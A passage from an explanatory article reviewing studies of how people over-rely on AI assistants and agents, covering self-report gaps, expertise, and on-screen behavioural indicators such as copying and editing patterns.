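This gap may overstate how much people misjudged their own habits, because they rated how they usually work and were then given an unfamiliar task. One senior designer said his involvement was high, but he sent only two prompts and pasted the whole assignment into one of them. He said he let the AI do the work because he didn't know how to do it. He may well have been more involved in a design project.

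Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their work (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI, but their work was no more complete or valid. A company that judges an AI tool by its employees' confidence could therefore be misled.

People who were observed to stay more involved understood their models better (a correlation of 0.73) but finished less of the task (−0.59). Those who understood the work best had completed 30 percent of it on average, compared with 76 percent for the others. Experts were more likely to break the problem into parts and direct the agent, but three of the eight experts could answer none of the questions about their own work. One of those three had handed the task to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result.

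Ma and colleagues studied only 20 people doing one task with a 30-minute limit, and they describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. They measured expertise by asking people about their skills, so the comparison between experts and novices depends partly on self-reports.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, although it had made them about 20 percent slower.

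Software might be able to detect overreliance from what people do on screen, even if they can't reliably describe their habits. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people recruited through two universities clicked, scrolled, typed and copied text while using a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked items needed to survive on the Moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had told the chatbot to include errors, then measured how far those errors affected each person's final work.

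Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into clips of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They then looked for groups of clips in which users had accepted unusually many or few errors, and found five patterns.

| What people did | Linked to more overreliance | Linked to less overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying text | Pasted 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted 1 to 3 times a minute, sometimes editing afterwards |
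| Starting the task | No clear pattern | Read the task carefully before using the chatbot |
| Consulting the chatbot | Returned to its answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked a series of items alone |
| Editing | Scrolled quickly, then pasted long passages | Clicked on particular places to type and delete |
| Hesitating | Paused and rewrote a question, then accepted the answer | No clear pattern |

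Copying may be more a result of overreliance than a warning sign of it. The researchers counted the planted errors left in the summary and the travel plan, and someone who pastes whole paragraphs will bring in any errors they contain. If the chatbot were right, the same copying would look efficient. A hospital that used copying to trigger warnings would also interrupt pharmacists who were copying correct doses.

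The people who hesitated and then accepted the answer resemble participants in Zheng and colleagues' clarifying-questions experiment, who usually accepted a faulty response when they had only a vague suspicion. But that pattern came from a small group, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its planted errors. When a participant asked about a wrong answer, the chatbot gave a plausible justification, whereas many ordinary models would have rechecked the answer or withdrawn it.

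Participants' own accounts were more useful here than in the data-science study. Some who had relied heavily on the chatbot said they had asked it for a ranking and followed it, while others who had relied on it less described starting with their own outline. The accounts may have been more useful because people describe a task they have just finished more accurately than their general habits. This explanation is tentative, because Liu and colleagues used the accounts to help interpret patterns they had already found in the recordings.

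Recordings can mislead too. An expert who reads a correct answer, checks it from memory and moves on may leave the same trace as someone who accepts it without thinking. In the study by Ma and colleagues, a designer with little knowledge of data science kept reading the agent's work, and a log would have shown her spending time on it. Only her spoken comments revealed that she couldn't judge it: "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".
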